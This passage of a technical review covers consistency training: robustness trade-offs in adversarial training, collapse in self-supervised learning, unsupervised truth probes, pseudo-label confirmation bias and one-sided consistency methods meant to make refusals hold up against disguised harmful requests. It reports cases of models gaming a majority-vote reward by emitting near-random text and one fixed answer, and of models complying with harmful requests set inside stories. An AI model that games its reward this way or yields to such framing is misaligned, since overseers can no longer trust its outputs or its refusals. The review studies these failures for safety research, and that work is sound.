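The most direct test of leveling down comes from Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They started with a network trained to classify clean and altered images correctly and to give a clean image and its altered version the same internal representation. They split the consistency penalty into "purification", which pulls the altered image's representation toward the clean one, and "corruption", which pulls the clean image's representation toward the altered one.

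When the penalty included both parts, its gradient was roughly perpendicular to that of the classification loss overall, and the two had opposite signs for over 40% of the parameters. Training with only the second part produced strong conflict between the gradients. Applying a stop-gradient to the clean representation, which leaves only the first part, removed most of the conflict.

On its own, the stop-gradient often didn't improve accuracy. In a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, it raised the average cosine between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean accuracy fell from 82.9% to 82.5% and robust accuracy from 46.5% to 45.2%. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations using averages over many images. Clean and altered images have different averages, so a shared set fits neither well. The stop-gradient weakens the consistency penalty,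 which lets the activations for the two kinds of image differ more and makes the mismatch worse. When training used separate averages for each kind, adding the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy from 84.4% to 85.5% and robust accuracy from 48.0% to 49.3%.

They then modified TRADES in the same way, also adding a classification loss on altered images. These results are for the same network and dataset:

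| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.3% | 48.5% |
| One-sided TRADES | 85.6% | 48.6% |
| … without the stop-gradient | 82.1% | 49.0% |
| … without separate averages | 80.9% | 49.9% |
| Full one-sided method, on representations | 87.8% | 49.0% |

The second and third rows differ only in the stop-gradient, which raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. Most of the two-sided version's loss on clean images therefore brought very little robustness in return, which is close to leveling down in the strict sense. The original two-sided penalty on representations also produced the most similar representations of clean and altered images of any method compared (a cosine of 0.9985, against 0.945 for the paper's full method), but the resulting network was far from the best.

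Earlier work had used similar one-sided targets. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combined TRADES with a frozen, ordinarily trained network that supplied the targets for extra unlabeled images. Another earlier defense, LBGAT, used a separate teacher network and scored about the same as one-sided TRADES in tests by Waseda and colleagues. They suggest that LBGAT worked partly because a separate teacher, like a stop-gradient, keeps training from pulling the outputs for clean images toward those for altered ones.

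Results from a larger network suggest that much of the supposed trade-off came from the training method. Zhang and colleagues report 95.3% clean accuracy for this network after ordinary training. In Waseda and colleagues' runs, a network of the same design reached 84.3% with TRADES and 90.9% with their full method, though the full method's robust accuracy was one point lower. The full method recovered about 60% of the loss, but this estimate is rough because the figures come from different laboratories and the method includes several other changes. The remaining four or five points could be a real trade-off or a failure that nobody has yet fixed.

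Later work hasn't settled this, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. The size of the trade-off varies a great deal. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training one defense against stronger attacks lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.5 points and raised robustness by 0.2 points. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), doubling the weight on unaltered images in training raised a smaller network's accuracy on both unaltered and strongly altered CIFAR-10 images, but a larger network gained 0.4 points on the unaltered images and lost 1.6 on the strongly altered ones.

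TRADES always includes a term that rewards the correct label on the clean image, which keeps pulling clean accuracy back up. The general consistency objective for language models has no such term, so leveling down could go further in them than in image classifiers. But most language models normalize each input separately instead of using averages over a batch, so clean and wrapped prompts don't distort each other's normalization. A stop-gradient might therefore help without the extra components that the image networks needed, though Waseda and colleagues did not test their method on such models.

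## Why do networks trained only to agree collapse to one answer, and what prevents it?

The image classifiers in the robustness experiments were trained to match correct labels as well as to be consistent. A network trained without labels, only to agree with itself, can do so perfectly by ignoring its input. If it gives the same output for every image, the distance between its outputs for any two views is zero, and no network can score better because a distance can't be negative. Machine learning researchers call this collapse.

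Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, produced this collapse on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. One network turned each image into ten numbers, another did the same for each class label, and training pulled each image's numbers toward those of its label. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept falling. By then the loss was shrinking mainly because the labels' numbers were converging. In a simplified version that they solved exactly, there is no collapse if the network can match every image to its label. But even a small share of images that it can't classify consistently starts a slow collapse after the early gains.

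### BYOL and SimSiam

Self-supervised learning aims to learn useful features from unlabeled images, usually by training a network to give similar outputs for two views of the same image. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR also train the network to give different outputs for different images, which rules out collapse to a constant output. In 2020, two methods dropped this second requirement, and their networks still didn't collapse.

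Researchers judge such a network by freezing it and then training a simple linear classifier on its outputs, this time with labels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, guessing gets 0.1%. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, report that a network with random parameters scored 1.4%. When they trained a second network to predict the random network's outputs, the second one scored 18.8%. A student can therefore end up much better than a bad teacher, and their method, BYOL, repeats this improvement continuously:

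1. Make two views of an image by cropping it, flipping it and changing its colors at random.
2. Feed the first view to the student, which turns it into a list of numbers. A small extra network, the predictor, turns that list into a guess at the teacher's output for the second view.
3. Feed the second view to the teacher, with a stop-gradient on the result.
4. Adjust the student and the predictor to bring the guess closer to the teacher's output.
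5. Blend a little of the student's parameters into the teacher's.

The two views also swap roles, so that each serves as the target once. BYOL reached 74.3%, two to five points below networks of the same design trained with labels. In shorter runs, Grill and colleagues varied how much of its old parameters the teacher kept at each step:

| Teacher | Share kept per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at its random start | 100% | 18.8% |
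| Slow average | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Slow average | 99% | 72.5% |
| Faster average | 90% | 68.4% |
| Replaced by the student at once | 0% | 0.3% |

The predictor mattered as much as the teacher. Without it, a slowly averaged teacher gave 0.2%.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the averaging. In their method, SimSiam, one network processes both views, with a predictor on one side and a stop-gradient on the other. It reached 67.7% accuracy. When they took out the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss dropped almost immediately to its lowest possible value, the network gave every image the same output, and accuracy was 0.1%.

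SimSiam succeeded without an averaged teacher, while the network in the last row of the table failed without one. Much of the difference seems to come from how fast the predictor learns. Grill and colleagues also got 66.5% without an averaged teacher once they made the predictor learn faster than the rest of the network.

Removing SimSiam's predictor also brought accuracy down to 0.1%. The loss has two halves, each with its own stop-gradient. Without a predictor, one half pulls the first view's output toward the second's, and the other pulls the second's toward the first's. Chen and He point out that the combined gradient then has the same direction as it would with no stop-gradient, but half the size.

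### Why the predictor and the stop-gradient work together

Chen and He suggested that SimSiam in effect alternates between solving two problems, as a clustering algorithm alternates between assigning points to groups and moving the groups' centers. They added that this doesn't explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. Tian, Chen and Ganguli offered an explanation based on linear networks in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021). Its simplest case needs only two parameters.

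Suppose each image is a single number x with mean 0 and variance 1, and each view adds independent noise with variance s. The network multiplies a view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by k. Collapse means w = 0. The loss is

½ E[ (k·w·x₁ − w·x₂)² ]

and the stop-gradient, if there is one, covers the target w·x₂. The average of x₁² is 1 + s and the average of x₁x₂ is 1. Differentiating with respect to w and dividing by w gives its growth rate during training:

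- with the stop-gradient, k[1 − (1 + s)k]
- without it, −[(1 − k)² + s(1 + k²)]

The second expression is negative for every value of k, so w shrinks to zero whatever the predictor does. The first can be positive. With s = 0.25, the rates are:

| k | Growth rate of w with stop-gradient | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.19 | −0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

Without the stop-gradient, lowering w shrinks both the prediction and the target, and so the difference between them. The stop-gradient makes training treat the target as fixed, so lowering w reduces the difference only when the prediction is too large. When the prediction is too small, training raises w. The target uses the same w, so the next prediction is compared with a larger target.

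Meanwhile, the predictor's multiplier k moves toward 1/(1 + s), here 0.8, which is the best multiplier for predicting one noisy view from another. If k starts below that value, w grows until k reaches it, then stops changing. Removing the predictor is equivalent to fixing k at 1. Predictions are then too large, so w shrinks with or without the stop-gradient, and the stop-gradient only halves the speed of the collapse.

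So the outcome depends on where training starts. If k starts far above 0.8 and w is small, w can shrink to zero before k comes down. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls every parameter toward zero, makes the starting point matter even more. In this example, with a decay rate of 0.1 and w and k starting equal, both go to zero if they start below about 0.12 and settle near 0.68 if they start above it. If the decay rate exceeds 0.2, they go to zero from any starting point.

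Tian and colleagues proved the general result for linear networks under some simplifying assumptions. To test the theory, they used the formula it implies to compute the predictor from the network's outputs instead of training it. On ImageNet this scored 72.4%, compared with 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor and 69.9% for a linear predictor trained in the ordinary way.

Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, dropped the extra assumptions. They proved that a linear network trained on the plain objective, without a stop-gradient or an averaged teacher, always collapses. They also proved that training with either device does not, in general, minimize any smooth function. This removes the apparent paradox, since a procedure that isn't minimizing the distance has no particular reason to end at its minimum. But it also leaves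 open what the procedure optimizes instead, and Ponce and colleagues write that it is "still unclear exactly what they learn".

Their results also show that the protection is incomplete. In 10,000 simulations of a small linear system, 18% of the runs with a stop-gradient and 7.2% of those with an averaged teacher went to zero. Large nonlinear networks may be safer, because zero is usually not a resting point for them. Still, when Ponce and colleagues trained a network on video with a stop-gradient, its accuracy rose, then declined late in training. Yao and colleagues found that a stop-gradient held accuracy steady in their digit experiment, but warn that rare collapses are still possible, especially in very long runs.

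### Avoiding collapse is not the same as keeping a good reference

These results are weak evidence for using stop-gradients in safety training. BYOL starts with a random teacher that has nothing worth preserving, and it works because the teacher changes. Freezing that teacher prevented collapse but limited accuracy to 18.8%. In safety training, the model already behaves well on plain requests, and that behavior should not change.

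SimSiam's stop-gradient does not keep anything where it is. Each view is the target in one half of the loss and the student in the other, and both views go through parameters that change at every step. Applying the same arrangement to refusals, without a predictor, would give no protection at all. Let p and q again be the probabilities of refusing a plain and a disguised request, and suppose training can move each freely. The penalty

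½(p − stop[q])² + ½(q − stop[p])²

moves p and q exactly as ½(p − q)² does, so they still meet at the midpoint. Anyone reading a description of a training method therefore needs to know which side has the stop-gradient, and whether the sides swap.

A frozen teacher gives a firmer guarantee against collapse than the training dynamics do. If its answers differ from prompt to prompt, a student that always gives the same answer can't match them all, so collapse is no longer a perfect solution. The guarantee depends on the prompts, because if the teacher refuses every prompt in the training set, the student can match it by refusing everything.

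### Outputs that vary but carry little information

A network can also collapse partway. Suppose it describes each image with 128 numbers, but they are all copies of the first. Each number varies a lot from image to image, but together they carry no more information than one. Researchers call this dimensional collapse, and they detect it by checking how many independent directions the outputs vary in.

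Even contrastive methods suffer from dimensional collapse. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) examined the 128-number outputs of a trained SimCLR network and found no variation in a number of directions. Pushing the outputs for different pictures apart had kept them from collapsing to a single point but hadn't made them vary in every direction. SimSiam has no term that pushes outputs apart, and the stop-gradient that prevents its complete collapse can still leave partial collapse. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) attributes SimSiam's poor results with two smaller networks to this partial dimensional collapse.

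According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), the amount of dimensional collapse often predicts how useful a network will be. The relationship is loose, though. In the SimSiam experiments with smaller networks, the most accurate version of one network had collapsed slightly more than a less accurate version.

The more direct remedy is to put the requirement that outputs differ into the loss. *VICReg* (2021) adds two terms to the usual distance between views. *Radial-VCReg* (2026), which builds on the method, writes the whole objective as

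L = λ₁ s(Z, Z′) + λ₂ [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + λ₃ [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

Here Z and Z′ hold the outputs for the two views of a batch of images, and s is the average squared distance between them. The variance term v penalizes any output number whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1. The covariance term c penalizes pairs of output numbers that rise and fall together.

If a network has two output numbers and both are constant, s and c are zero, but v is about 1 for each view. If both vary with a standard deviation of 1 but the second copies the first, s and v are zero and c is 1. All three terms can reach zero only if the two numbers vary and are uncorrelated. Barlow Twins, a related method, has a similar effect because it trains each output number to correlate perfectly with its counterpart in the other view and not at all with the others.

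Maximizing the variance of a network's outputs can prevent complete collapse but still leave dimensional collapse. *Towards a Unified Theoretical Understanding of Non-contrastive Learning via Rank Differential Mechanism* (2023) tested this with a fully symmetric version of SimSiam. This version showed that asymmetry isn't necessary to prevent complete collapse, but it had worse dimensional collapse than SimSiam and clearly lower accuracy.

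*LeJEPA* (2025) goes further by adding a loss term that pushes the outputs toward a bell-shaped distribution in every direction. With this term, the network avoided collapse on images without a predictor or a teacher. But an explicit term still competes with the pressure to agree. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) applied LeJEPA to time series, where it often collapsed until the researchers changed how they generated the views.

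*Panda* (2025), a system for particle physics data, illustrates two ways that probabilities can collapse. The network may spread its probability evenly over all categories for every input, or put all of it on the same category every time. In both cases the student matches the teacher exactly, so the gradient vanishes and training can't undo the collapse. *Panda* uses two corrections, one that makes the probabilities more decisive and one that keeps any single category from dominating. A language model that always refuses would be an example of the second kind. Forcing its behavior to vary would help only if the training prompts included harmless requests, because if every prompt were harmful, the model should refuse them all.

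### Consistent answers need not be true

The best-known use of a pure consistency objective on language models, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe (a very small classifier) on the model's activations and leaves the model itself unchanged. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out whether a model's activations contain the right answer to a question even when its output is wrong. The method takes a yes–no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It runs both versions through the model and trains the probe to turn each set of activations into a probability that the answer given is true. Before training the probe, it subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe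 doesn't simply detect the last word.

The probe has no labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one of the two answers is right, so the probabilities should add up to 1. For each question, the loss is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, but a probe that answers 0.5 to everything makes it zero. The second term penalizes low confidence. It is 0.25 for the probe that always answers 0.5, and close to zero if either of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe could also make the second term small by calling both answers false, which would be useless, but the first term rules that out.

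Across ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favoring one option. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's did not drop. Swapping "true" and "false" everywhere leaves the answers equally consistent, so consistency alone cannot determine which label is which. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better.

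That ambiguity is part of a larger one. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an odd number of letters. When the question has the property, the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. When it doesn't, the probe does the reverse. The probabilities always add up to 1 and are always confident, so both terms are zero.

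The proof shows only that such probes could exist, not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took movie reviews that a probe was supposed to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, a failure close to the sycophancy that consistency training is meant to fix.

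Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the confidence term does more than block the 0.5 answer. On five datasets where the full method scored between 87% and 100%, average accuracy was 81% to 100% with the confidence term alone, but only 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone. The consistency term still did poorly when they made the 0.5 solution impossible by other means. The confidence term seems to help because it steers the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. Such a direction is likely to track truth when the statements in a dataset differ mainly in whether they are true. If something else varies more, the term steers the probe toward that instead, as it presumably did with Alice's opinions.

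Newer methods have not solved this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting true answers out of a model without labels for the task. One dataset consists of public statements that differ in both accuracy and political leaning. Most of the methods found the political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. Neither training on easier questions with known answers nor combining that training with the label-free methods reliably fixed the problem.

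## What happens when a model learns from its own mistaken labels?

A probe trained only for consistency can learn the wrong property, because its loss doesn't include any correct answers. In semi-supervised learning, researchers provide some correct answers by labeling a small share of the training images, perhaps 500 out of 45,000. The network guesses labels for the rest, and a guess it then trains on is called a pseudo-label.

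Many of the network's guesses are right, and it can learn a good deal from them. But training on a wrong guess makes the network more confident in it, so the network repeats the guess, trains on it again and becomes more confident still. Machine learning researchers call this loop confirmation bias, a term borrowed from psychology. A student model can also copy errors from a frozen teacher, but the teacher's errors stay fixed, while a model that teaches itself can make its own errors worse.

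### How a guess becomes a certainty

Suppose a network is given an unlabeled photograph of a cat and assigns "dog" a probability of 60% and "cat" 40%. Plain pseudo-labeling treats "dog" as the correct label. Let p be the probability of "dog" and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) the score that the network converts into p. With the usual loss, −ln p, a training step of size 1 raises z by 1 − p. The table shows the effect of training on this photograph alone. The last column gives the number of steps with the correct label needed to bring "dog" back below 50%.

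| Steps trained on "dog" | Probability of "dog" | Correct steps needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1 |
| 1 | 69% | 2 |
| 10 | 91% | 3 |
| 100 | 99% | 6 |

Even after 100 training steps on the wrong label, six steps on the correct one would be enough to fix the error. The error lasts because the photograph comes with no label, so the network keeps training on its own answer, "dog".

The error grows here because training rounds the network's guess up to certainty. If the network trained on its own 60/40 split instead, the gradient would be zero and the error would stay at 60%. Training that rewards confidence in some other way also makes the error grow.

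A real network uses the same parameters for every photograph, so learning from correct guesses about other cats can fix its mistake on this one. Pseudo-labeling works when this happens, but it fails when the network makes the same mistake about many cats at once.

### Repairing plain pseudo-labeling

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues measured the damage this loop does in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019). Their network used its full probabilities as pseudo-labels, with one extra loss term that rewards confident predictions and another that discourages putting every image in the same class. They then tried two fixes.

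The first repair, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label 70% cat, 30% truck. The network rarely trains on a label of 100%, which keeps its confidence down. The second repair guarantees at least 16 labeled images in every batch of 100. With 500 labels, a random batch would contain about one labeled image.

These are the error rates on held-out images. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

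| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| With 16 labeled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

With 500 labels, plain pseudo-labeling may have made the network less accurate than training on the labeled images alone. A network trained only on labeled images had an error rate of about 44% on the test set, though it also benefited from dropout and extra image alterations. With 4,000 labels, a random batch of CIFAR-10 images already contains about nine labeled ones, and guaranteeing 16 makes little difference.

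The repairs don't work reliably in every network. When Arazo and colleagues used both in a different network with 500 labels, the error rate was 29.5%. Adding mild dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and random color changes lowered it to 10.9%.

### Choosing a better teacher

Other researchers tried to improve the targets themselves. The simplest design, the Π-model, has no separate teacher. Laine and Aila (2016) describe it in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*. One network processes each image twice, with different random alterations and different dropout. The loss is the ordinary classification loss on labeled images plus a penalty on the squared difference between the two outputs. Averaging over two random versions of an image guards against answers that depend on irrelevant details, but the penalty pulls each output toward the other,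 so a good answer can move toward a bad one. Laine and Aila increased the penalty's weight slowly over the first 80 passes through the data. When they increased it too quickly, the network got stuck in a solution that didn't classify anything meaningfully, a failure related to the constant-output collapse described earlier.

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, replaced one side of the comparison with a teacher that is a moving average of recent students, and treated its output as a constant. The average is usually more accurate than the latest student, so a single noisy step is less likely to produce a wrong target. On photographs of house numbers with 250 labels, the error rate was 9.7% with the Π-model and 4.4% with the averaged teacher. With all 73,257 labels, both methods had an error rate of 2.5%. The methods differ in both the averaging and the constant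 target, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

In *Dual Student*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out a weakness of using a moving average of the student as the teacher. As training settles down, the student changes less, so the average of its recent versions approaches the student. If each update gives 99.9% of the weight to the teacher's old parameters and the student stops changing, less than 1% of the difference between teacher and student remains after 5,000 steps. By then the teacher shares the student's mistakes and, Ke and colleagues argue, can make them irreversible.

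They instead trained two students from different random starting points. A student may teach the other about an image only if its answer is stable, meaning that it gives the same label to two altered versions of the image and is confident about at least one. If both students' answers are stable, the more consistent student teaches the other. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, they report that this lowered the error rate from 16.8% to 12.4%.

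The criticism of the moving average seems right, but using two students only partly addresses it, because they can correct mistakes that only one of them makes but not the ones they share. In *DualFete*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in medical scans, where the edges of organs are often ambiguous. They found that both Mean Teacher and a method in which two models label images for each other ended up with many persistent errors, and that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels hardly changed during training.

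*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) returns to a single network but applies a stricter rule for which guesses to use. The network first sees an image that has only been flipped or shifted a little. If it gives some class a probability of at least 95%, that class becomes the pseudo-label for a heavily distorted version of the same image. Otherwise, training ignores the guess. The cat in the example would not have been given the pseudo-label "dog", because 60% is below the threshold.

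Sohn and colleagues tested the main designs in the same code, with these error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Source of the target | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π-model | The same network, on another version | 54.3% | 14.0% |
| Pseudo-labeling | The network's own confident guess | 49.8% | 16.1% |
| Mean Teacher | A moving average of the network | 32.3% | 9.2% |
| FixMatch | A confident guess on a milder version | 5.1% | 4.3% |

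FixMatch trains a model to give a heavily distorted image the same label it gave a mildly altered version. Training broke down early when the pseudo-labels came from the heavily distorted images instead. When both versions were only mildly altered, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above chance. So FixMatch needs one version to be much harder than the other, and the pseudo-label has to come from the easier one. Because the pseudo-label is a fixed class, it also stops gradients from flowing through the mildly altered image.

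A threshold filters out wrong guesses made with low confidence, but not those made with high confidence. A 95% threshold also excludes almost every guess early in training, so the network learns from the few labeled images alone and starts to memorize them, according to Zhu, Ke and Lau (2023) in *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning*. They replaced the fixed threshold with an estimate of how likely each guess is to be correct, which they updated throughout training. This lowered FixMatch's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 13.8% to 7.5% with 40 labels, but made almost no difference with 4,000.

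### What correct labels add

A network that swaps "cat" and "dog" everywhere is as consistent as before, like a probe that swaps "true" and "false". A moving-average teacher would make the same swap, and the swapped labels would still pass a confidence threshold. Only the loss on labeled images would rise, because only those labels show which answers are right.

Most methods use this information only to train the student. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also uses it to train the teacher. The teacher labels a batch of images, and the student takes one training step on those labels. The method then tests the student on images with known labels. Training makes the teacher more likely to give such labels again if the step improved the student's performance, and less likely if the step worsened it.

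Yi and colleagues use the same kind of feedback and write it as

δ = L(θ) − L(θ′)

where L is the student's loss on labeled images, θ its parameters before the step and θ′ its parameters after. For a small step, δ is proportional to the dot product of two gradients, one from the pseudo-labels and one from the correct labels. It is positive when the pseudo-labels push the student in a direction that also improves its answers on labeled images.

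Pham and colleagues illustrate the benefit of feedback with 2,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, only six of them labeled. An ordinary classifier got those six right but drew the boundary in the wrong place. In a typical run, a student trained on that classifier's pseudo-labels misclassified half of all points, including some of the six. With feedback, the teacher usually corrected itself and the student found the right boundary. With labels for 10% of ImageNet's images, feedback raised accuracy to 73.9%, compared with 68.1% for the method they had used to help train the teacher.

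A few labeled examples are enough only if they represent their classes well. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labeled image per class. Median accuracy was 78% when those ten images were typical of their classes, but only 10%, the same as chance, when they were outliers.

Correcting mistaken labels also seems to require a minimum number of true labels. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained a descendant of FixMatch on the crescents with 20, 10, 5 and 2 labels per class. The pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 20, 10 and 5 labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. Most of the correcting happened in the first 25 of 200 training steps. Adding extra pseudo-labels from another source helped more at the start than later, as one would expect if early mistakes lead to more mistakes.

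### Language models that vote on their own answers

Developers often train language models on math problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This requires known answers, but in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tried to train a model without them. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution that ended in the most common answer earned the reward.

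The vote is a pseudo-label and can magnify an error, as rounding does. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins a vote among 32 solutions about 87% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that, for a single problem, training on such votes pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

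On two sets of problems, Shafayat and colleagues' model did about as well at its peak as one trained on the correct answers. On a third, harder set called DAPO, accuracy on separate tests rose for roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. All 32 solutions to a problem therefore agreed, which earned the model nearly the full reward.

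A model can reach this state without losing the ability to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model that had trained on science questions. One question asked for the mass of sugar in a solution and the other for the top speed of a wheel. The model solved both correctly in its reasoning, but gave 0 as its final answer to each and earned full reward.

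### Why wrong votes sometimes do no harm

The proof about a single problem leaves out the effect of the other problems in the batch, which Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In a typical batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Of 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong, the combined update still pushed the model toward the right answer on 82%.

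Their explanation is that wrong votes on different problems move the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while correct votes move it in a common direction and add up. To test this, they started with correct rewards and flipped about 20% of them. When they chose the flips at random, the expected direction of the update did not change. When they flipped the same share by a rule, marking long correct solutions wrong and short incorrect ones right, the cosine between the new direction and the original fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, the cosine was negative.

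Laine and Aila had seen something similar in images when they replaced half of the house-number labels with random ones. A version of their method that averages past predictions still learned to classify almost perfectly. A network's own mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because they can share a cause.

By this measure, rewarding a model for its own confidence is riskier than rewarding it for agreeing with the majority. A confidence reward favors the same kind of solution on every problem, so its errors add up. After correcting for solution length, Wilson and colleagues found a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 with the correct direction on one family of models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on another. For majority votes, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

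They also trained a model on majority votes for 20 steps. The accuracy of a single answer on a standard math test rose by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training on correct answers. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 solutions rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on correct answers. So the model mostly learned to give on the first try the answer it would have reached by voting. It also learned some new answers. Of 66 hard test problems whose majority answer was wrong at first, 13 had a correct majority answer afterwards, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

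These runs were too short to rule out a later collapse. They covered about 5,000 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600, counting 16 per step. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive steps had a little in common and accumulated slightly faster than random errors would.

Shafayat and colleagues themselves provide the better evidence that gains can last. They kept only the easiest third of the DAPO problems and trained on them three times, for about as many steps as one pass through the full set. Accuracy did not collapse, and it reached about the same level as training on the full set with correct answers. They could pick the easy problems without knowing any answers, by choosing those on which the model gave the same answer most often. The majority answer is presumably right more often on such problems, and the model may learn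 to solve them more easily than it learns to give one answer to everything.

Taking the votes from a frozen copy of the original model also kept training stable, with similar accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, however, frozen labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the useful update. Both findings could hold if the model learns more from fresh votes at first and frozen ones are safer over a long run.

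Checking the model against correct answers is still the simplest protection. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used the known answers only to decide when to stop training. This let them stop close to peak performance on all of their other tests.

The condition that makes wrong votes harmless probably fails for refusals. A model that complies whenever a harmful request is set inside a story makes the same mistake every time, so its errors would add up instead of canceling, and voting among its replies to such requests would reward compliance. If the model refuses the plain request, taking the label from that reply avoids the problem, as FixMatch takes its label from the more mildly altered image.

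## How does training only one side of each pair protect the good side?

Taking the label from the model's reply to the plain request means holding one side of the pair fixed and moving only the other. Let p and q again be the probabilities that a model refuses a plain harmful request and a disguised one, starting at 95% and 40%. The two-sided penalty ½(p − q)² pulls both to the midpoint. The one-sided version is

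½(q − p₀)²

where p₀ is the initial model's refusal rate on the plain request, a constant. Only a change in q can reduce this penalty. If training can move p and q separately, p stays at 95% and q rises to meet it.

Three methods apply this idea to whole answers or to activations.

### Copying the model's own clean answer

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is the oldest of the three. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed it to stop irrelevant hints from swaying a model's reasoning:

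1. Give the model a question without a hint and save the answer it writes, including the reasoning.
2. Add a hint to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B. Chua and colleagues picked the suggested option at random, so the hint was sometimes right.
3. Train the model to write the saved answer when it sees the question with the hint.

For a saved answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

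L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(yₜ | earlier tokens of y, wrapped prompt)

where π_θ is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the next token. The saved text is fixed before training begins. Training changes how probable the model finds that text after the wrapped prompt. Over many saved answers, the loss is lowest when the model responds to wrapped prompts exactly as the initial model responded to clean ones.

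The source of the training answers matters. Irpan and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, without any hints. Its accuracy was 90.3% before training and 89.1% after BCT on its own answers, but it fell to 66.4% after BCT on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model.

### Matching the initial model's activations

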